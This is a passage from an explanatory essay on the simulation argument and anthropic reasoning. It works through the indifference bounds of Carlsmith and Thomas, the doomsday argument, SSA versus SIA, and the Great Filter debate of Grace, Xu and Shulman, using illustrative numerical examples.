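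This means your credence can be at most one in a million that you are an unsimulated person in a world where simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 999,999 to 1. The limit doesn't depend on what we know about computers, so it avoids most of Birch's criticism. It also applies to any class that meets Carlsmith's conditions, so we don't need to find the one correct class. But it doesn't show that you are simulated, because you could instead lower your credence that there are so many simulated people. Carlsmith isn't sure how far to do that and how far to raise your credence that you are simulated.

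Carlsmith is also unsure how different from us the simulated people can be. Suppose the government will simulate only squid people with tentacles for arms. You are clearly not one of them. But in other possible worlds, lions simulate humans who wrongly expect to simulate squids, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think these worlds less likely in advance. If he is right, the class extends to every creature that seems to live early in its civilisation's history. He finds this counterintuitive, but he can't see a relevant difference between the squid case and the bookshelf case.

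The cases may differ in how well we can compare the prior credences. Weatherson warns that having no reason to think some evidence more likely on one hypothesis is different from having a reason to think it equally likely on both. We have such a reason with specks of light, because the specks are random, but with lions and squid we mostly don't know how the likelihoods compare. They don't have to be exactly equal, though. If your dull life is a million times more likely for an unsimulated person, but simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by a billion to one, the odds that you are simulated are still a thousand to one.

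### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas agrees that if we are simulated, we can't have much evidence about how many unsimulated people there are. So he asks what we should expect on the assumption that we are not simulated, when we can mostly take our evidence at face value. He also replaces the actual ratio of simulated to unsimulated people with the expected ratio, which is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. This can be high even if there will probably be no simulations at all. His result is:

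odds that I am simulated ≥ expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in my class, given that I am unsimulated

Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that simulated people in our class outnumber unsimulated ones by a million to one. The expected ratio is then at least 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000, so the odds that you are simulated are at least 10,000 to 1.

To see why, let u be your credence that you are unsimulated. Your credence that you are an unsimulated person in a million-to-one world is then u/100. By indifference, your credence that you are a simulated person in such a world must be a million times greater, or 10,000u. Your credence that you are simulated is therefore at least 10,000 times your credence that you are not.

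The class has to capture all your relevant evidence. Thomas suggests the class of people to whom the world looks roughly like Earth in the twenty-first century, including its apparent physics and history. Once you know that you are in this class, further details such as your name and address should change neither the odds that you are simulated nor the expected ratio. This only needs to hold approximately. If the details favoured being unsimulated by a factor of 100 and left the expected ratio unchanged, the odds in the example would still be at least 100 to 1. Defining the class by everything you know would guarantee that it captures all your evidence, but the expected ratio in so narrow a class might be tiny.

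Weatherson's objection is harder for Thomas to answer than for Bostrom, because Thomas doesn't assume that most people are under an illusion. He replies that the way things look already makes it very likely that we are simulated, and so that much of the vast, lifeless universe is fake. This may be enough to stop us from knowing that it is real, though he admits he has no compelling argument for this.

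Carlsmith questions the 1% instead. He imagines a world where simulations look impossibly expensive, a permanent law forbids them and an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Forecasters there assume they are not simulated, but still give a one in a billion chance that a billion billion ancestor-simulations will be run. By Thomas's reasoning, these people should be almost certain they are simulated.

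Carlsmith thinks they can avoid this by changing the forecast. In the earlier example, suppose you start with 99% credence that you are unsimulated and there are no simulations, and 1% that you are unsimulated in a million-to-one world. Indifference rules out the second figure. Thomas keeps the 99-to-1 proportion between the two, so both shrink to almost nothing. If you instead left the 99% alone and moved nearly all of the 1% to being simulated, you would be only about 1% confident that you were simulated. But if you then assumed that you were unsimulated, you would have to give a million-to-one world a chance of about one in a hundred million. This approach is consistent, but nothing we know about computers or our descendants seems to justify such a low figure.

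### Finding simulations in our own world

Bostrom holds that if you found a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds, you should become confident that you are simulated too. You would have learned that civilisations like yours run such simulations, even though you wouldn't be living in one of the laboratory's own.

Thomas shares Peter Lewis's objection that most simulated worlds may contain no simulations. He argues that discovering simulations in your own world is relevant evidence, so your reference class must shrink to people whose worlds also contain them. The ratio of simulated to unsimulated people may be lower in this class than in the original. In his example of 100 simulated worlds that each run 100 more, the new class excludes 99% of worlds, all of them simulated. If simulators always stopped their creations from running simulations, the ratio would fall to zero,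 and discovering a simulation in your world would prove that you were unsimulated.

Thomas adds that you might learn only that there appear to be simulations in the laboratory, since you can't see what is going on inside the computers. He doesn't see why a simulated person should be much more likely than an unsimulated one to find apparent simulations.

Whether the discovery should raise or lower your credence also depends on what you believed before. Someone already convinced that reality was like Thomas's example would become slightly less confident of being simulated. Someone who was 99% sure that there were no simulations anywhere, and who gave the remaining 1% to Thomas's example, would start out about 1% confident of being simulated. Discovering the laboratory rules out the world without simulations, along with the 10,000 simulated worlds that contain none. Of the 101 worlds that remain,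 100 are simulated, so if all worlds have equal populations, this person's credence should rise to about 99%. Bostrom is right about this person, as long as simulated people can run simulations too.

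## What doomsday reasoning does to the three alternatives

The doomsday argument seems to support the first horn, on which almost no civilisations become posthuman, but does not entail it. If humanity will end soon, it will probably never become posthuman, and the same may be true of other civilisations. However, the doomsday argument concerns how many humans will ever live, while the first horn concerns how many civilisations reach a certain level of technology, so either conclusion could be true without the other. Bostrom points out that humanity might stay near its present level of technology for a very long time, in which case the first horn could be true with trillions of people still to be born. A small population could also develop posthuman technology within a century and die out soon afterwards. Humanity would then have become posthuman even though the total number of humans was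 low.

The doomsday argument is also about humanity in particular, while the simulation argument is about civilisations in general. Bostrom reasons that if almost all civilisations fail, we should expect to fail too, unless we have evidence that we are special. It is harder to infer the fate of other civilisations from our own. If we learned that a giant meteor was about to hit the Earth, we would know that humanity was finished, but we would learn very little about anyone else.

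Doomsday reasoning can apply to other civilisations if your reference class includes their members. Humans are then a tiny part of the class, so your early birth rank is little evidence about humanity in particular. It favours hypotheses on which people at an early stage make up a large share of all observers, which is evidence that few civilisations later become much larger. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) note in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* that the doomsday argument supports the first horn if the reference class includes all observers. If the class leaves out posthumans, the argument instead supports the claim that few civilisations have vastly more people before maturity than humanity has had so far. This makes a long and populous stagnation less likely, so it counts against one way the first horn could be true.

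### Civilisations of different sizes

Bostrom and Kulczycki mention the doomsday argument only in an endnote. Their paper mainly corrects a mistake in Bostrom's formula for f_sim, which assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as the average real one. The formula fails if the civilisations that never mature are much more populous than those that do.

In an example modelled on theirs, ninety-nine civilisations mature after 100 billion people have lived in each, and every one then simulates its own history 1,000 times. One other civilisation never matures, but it lasts so long that a quintillion people (10^18) live in it. Bostrom's formula gives a simulated share of 99.9%. The true share is about 1%, because the one huge civilisation has about 100 times as many people as all the simulations combined. All three alternatives are therefore false, since almost all the civilisations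 mature, all the mature ones run simulations, and almost nobody is simulated.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first is to assume that civilisations which never run many simulations don't have astronomically more people before maturity than those that do. A limit of a million times as many is enough. If the simulating civilisations had about 100 billion people each, the others would need to average more than 100 million billion to exceed this limit. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that number would take about 100 million years, which Bostrom and Kulczycki think is ample time for a species like ours to mature or die out.

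The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. We can rank the people in each history by how close their births were to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history has at most one person who is the billionth closest, however long it lasts. In the illustration, the huge civilisation therefore contains at most one such person, while the simulations contain 99,000. If you are the billionth closest, you should still think you are probably simulated, even though most people are not.

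This works only if nothing else you know suggests that you are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of such evidence. Suppose we knew that civilisations that run ancestor-simulations always start within a year of building their first one-megahertz processor, and that they shut down any simulated civilisation that hasn't done the same within a few years. We built ours decades ago and have run no ancestor-simulations, so we could infer that we were probably not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no actual evidence of this kind.

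Wehr (2017) tried to formalise both repairs in predicate logic, reported serious errors in each, and argued that the corrected versions are much less impressive. The doomsday argument could also help fill the gap, since it counts against enormous populations before maturity, but Bostrom and Kulczycki don't want the simulation argument to rely on it.

### Three possible worlds

A small calculation shows how the different rules affect the three alternatives. It starts with three possible worlds, each given a credence of one third before you consider your own position. The figures are only illustrative, and a unit can be any fixed number of people.

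| World | Who lives there | SSA over all observers | SSA over people like us | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 unit of people like us, then extinction | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |
| Q | 1 unit of people like us, 999 units of posthumans | under 0.1% | 33% | 0.1% |
| S | 1 original unit of people like us, 999 simulated units like us, 999 units of posthumans | 33% | 33% | 99.8% |

If the civilisation in each world is typical of civilisations in general, D represents the first horn, Q the second and S the third.

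Under SSA over all observers, you ask how likely a random observer is to be someone like us. The probability is 1 in world D, 1/1,000 in world Q, and 1,000/1,999, or about one half, in world S. Since the worlds started with equal credence, their final credences are proportional to these probabilities. The credence in D doubles, the credence in Q falls almost to zero, and the credence in S stays about the same. With these numbers, doomsday reasoning mainly shifts credence from the second horn to the first. A future full of posthumans makes people like us unusual, unless the posthumans also create a great many people like us.

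If the reference class contains only people like us, everyone in it is like us in all three worlds, so Bostrom's roughly even split between the alternatives stays the same. SIA weights each world by the number of people like us, which is one unit in D, one in Q and 1,000 in S. It therefore overwhelmingly favours the third alternative.

The result for S under SSA over all observers depends on the ratio of simulated people to posthumans. If S had 999,000 simulated units and 999 posthuman ones, D and S would end up with about 50% each. If the posthumans in Q and S numbered 999,000 units and the simulated people only 999, D would end up with 99.9%. Q ends up with a low probability even if its starting credence is high. If Q started at 90% and the other two at 5% each, Q would end up at about 1%.

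SIA raises the probability of S more when there are more simulated people, but a low enough starting credence can offset this. Someone who started with a credence of one in a thousand in S would end up at about 50%.

The three worlds leave out long stagnation. In a fourth world, another 999 units of people live after us, but their civilisation never matures. If those later people are in our reference class, only one member in a thousand was born as early as we were. Doomsday reasoning therefore counts against this world as heavily as against Q, even though this world, like D, is a case of the first horn. Doomsday reasoning supports only the version of the first horn in which civilisations fail while they are still small.

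### Birth rank inside a simulation

S doesn't lose probability, because your apparent birth rank doesn't show that you come early among all the humans who would exist if S were true. If you are simulated, your true rank among all humans, including simulated ones, depends on how many simulations ran before yours. If 500 complete histories of 100 billion people came first, someone who seemed to be the 100 billionth human would really be about the 50 trillionth. You would still know your place within your own history, but every other history has someone in that place too. If you could be sure that you belonged to the original history, however, SSA over all observers would give D a probability of 99.85% and S only about 0.05%.

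In *The doomsday simulation argument* (2004), István Aranyosi combines the two arguments and concludes, more optimistically, that humanity will almost certainly become posthuman before it goes extinct and that we are almost certainly not simulated. If the simulation argument is sound, this leaves the second alternative. That alternative holds in world Q, which loses credence under two of the three rules in the table and gains under none.

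Aranyosi's two conclusions are hard to accept together. Doubt about your birth rank can weaken the case for early extinction only while there is a fair chance that you are simulated. Once you are almost sure that you aren't, you know your rank again, and the ordinary doomsday calculation applies. You could use SIA to cancel that calculation, but SIA would then imply that you probably are simulated.

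Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, take Aranyosi to assume that the two arguments cancel out, and reply that the arguments reinforce each other. Birth ranks have a known order only within a single simulation, so doomsday reasoning should apply only to the one we are in. They conclude that we are probably in a simulation and that it will probably end soon. To argue that it will end soon, they use Gott's version of the doomsday argument, which ignores any other evidence about how long something will last. They also argue, independently of Gott, that short simulations are probably more common because they take fewer resources to run.

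Bostrom raised a similar possibility in 2003. Simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power, in which case we should expect our simulators to stop the simulation when we are about to become posthuman. Our civilisation would then end early even though the first horn was false, because some civilisation must have matured to simulate us. Bostrom therefore says that if simulators are likely to do this, our best hope is that the second horn is true.

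### SIA and the Great Filter

SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday shift, but Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that it produces a new one. She started from the fact that we see no sign of aliens. From this, Robin Hanson had inferred in 1998 that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, makes it extremely rare for a star to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The obstacle may be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations at our stage hardly ever expand.

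In a simple model, the chance that a star produces an expanding civilisation is the product of two probabilities:

p_develops · p_expands

Here p_develops is the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and p_expands is the chance that such a civilisation then spreads through space. The lack of visible alien civilisations suggests that the product is tiny, but we can't infer from this which factor is responsible.

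Suppose one star in 10 billion produces a civilisation that expands. If the filter is early, one star in 10 billion might produce a civilisation like ours, and all of those civilisations expand. If it is late, one star in a million might produce one, and only one in 10,000 of those expands. We would expect equally empty skies in both cases, but the late filter leaves 10,000 times as many civilisations at our stage. SIA therefore multiplies the odds of a late filter by 10,000, so a starting credence of 1% becomes 99%. Grace says that even if you began with a one in a billion chance that half the filter lay ahead, you would end up fairly confident of a large future filter.

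In the ordinary doomsday argument, our early birth rank offsets the boost that SIA gives to a large future. This cancellation fails with the Great Filter, because the hypotheses also disagree about how many civilisations are at our stage, and we have no known early rank among them to offset the boost. Grace concludes in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that SIA makes doomsday reasoning stronger in this case. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), she finds that SIA reliably raises the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of SSA varies with the parameters of the model.

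But a late filter need not mean extinction. Olson and Ord give an example in which you are undecided whether civilisations can expand at up to a tenth of the speed of light or up to nine tenths. SIA makes you 99.9% confident of the lower speed, because slower expansion leaves room for about 1,000 times as many civilisations to have arisen by now. In the extreme case, travel between stars might be impossible. A civilisation confined to its own star system could still become posthuman, and by Bostrom's estimates it could run enormous numbers of ancestor-simulations on a single planet-sized computer. Grace's argument therefore supports the first horn only if civilisations fail before they mature.

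### Simulated people and late failure

Grace's argument assumes that people who seem to be at our stage live only in young civilisations. Mark Xu and Carl Shulman drop this assumption in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021). Suppose that, per galaxy, an intergalactic civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation as would exist if young civilisations were common and always failed. Other things being equal, SIA then favours expansion with simulations over Grace's late failure by a trillion to one.

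Doubts about whether such simulations are possible make little difference. Even if you gave them only a one in a million chance of being feasible and conscious, a factor of a trillion would still raise the odds to about a million to one in their favour. Xu and Shulman point out that anyone who lets SIA outweigh ordinary evidence about the filter has little reason not to do the same here.

On their account, SIA counts heavily against the first two alternatives and leads to the third. It favours worlds where expanding civilisations are common enough to claim most of the resources that could run simulations. Beyond that point, more civilisations would add few simulated people, so SIA does not strongly favour any particular failure rate for unsimulated civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar argument earlier.

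This answers Grace on the fate of civilisations in general, but it is less reassuring about our own. If you assume you are unsimulated, the simulated people no longer count, and SIA again favours a late filter. If you are simulated, your simulation may be short. Both points came up in the online discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Its author reported that SIA doesn't imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. A commenter replied that SIA still implies doom for us, whether or not we are simulated.

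Xu and Shulman work out what follows from SIA without endorsing it. They would prefer something closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which is about how to act in such cases rather than which probabilities to assign.

### The price of accepting SIA

The main reason for rejecting SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, in which a philosopher uses SIA to favor the theory with more observers so strongly that he thinks physicists needn't run an experiment to test it. The argument from SIA to the third alternative uses the same kind of reasoning, with simulated people as the extra observers.

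Carlsmith prefers SIA to SSA, and thinks we should consider accepting this result. One of his points is that nobody should be certain of SIA. If you give it 50%, and otherwise consider the two theories equally likely, your credence in the more populous theory is about 75%, and the experiment is well worth running. In the three-world example, someone equally divided between SIA and either version of SSA would give S about 67%. This uncertainty makes a believer in SIA less dogmatic in practice, but it doesn't show that acting on SIA alone would be sensible.

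Adelstein's *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) repeats this point and, again like Carlsmith, adds that SSA is presumptuous too. Suppose archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like modern humans once lived. A philosopher who accepts SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, we would be very unlikely to come so late. Bostrom's remedy of narrowing the reference class would be awkward here, since the example stipulates that these people were just like us.

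Adelstein also gives a positive argument for the presumptuous philosopher, using the example of a vast number of eggs that would each hatch into a different person. On one hypothesis they all hatch, and on another only a few million do. If you hatch, you have strong evidence that they all did. This would be plainly right if you had spent a few seconds inside the egg wondering whether you would hatch, and Adelstein thinks those few seconds can't make a difference. Bostrom could reply that they do, because someone who has wondered in the egg already exists. He and Olum have the same disagreement about the volunteers.

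SIA has a clear advantage in handling future chance events. Suppose a bomb will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 is 47, and humanity will otherwise have an enormous future. On the views Adelstein opposes, you should expect the number to be 47. SIA leaves the chance at one in fifty because it cancels the doomsday shift.

SIA does let you draw such conclusions about the past. If a poker game a century ago decided whether a huge number of people would exist, SIA can make you confident that somebody was dealt an extremely unlikely run of royal flushes. Adelstein finds this acceptable because we often infer unlikely past events from present evidence.

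The difference between past and future also explains why SIA favours the third horn. If you knew that you belonged to the original history, SIA would leave D, Q and S at one third each, because each contains one original unit of people like us. It would give you no reason to expect humanity to mature or to run simulations. S reaches 99.8% only because a civilisation may already have matured and simulated you.
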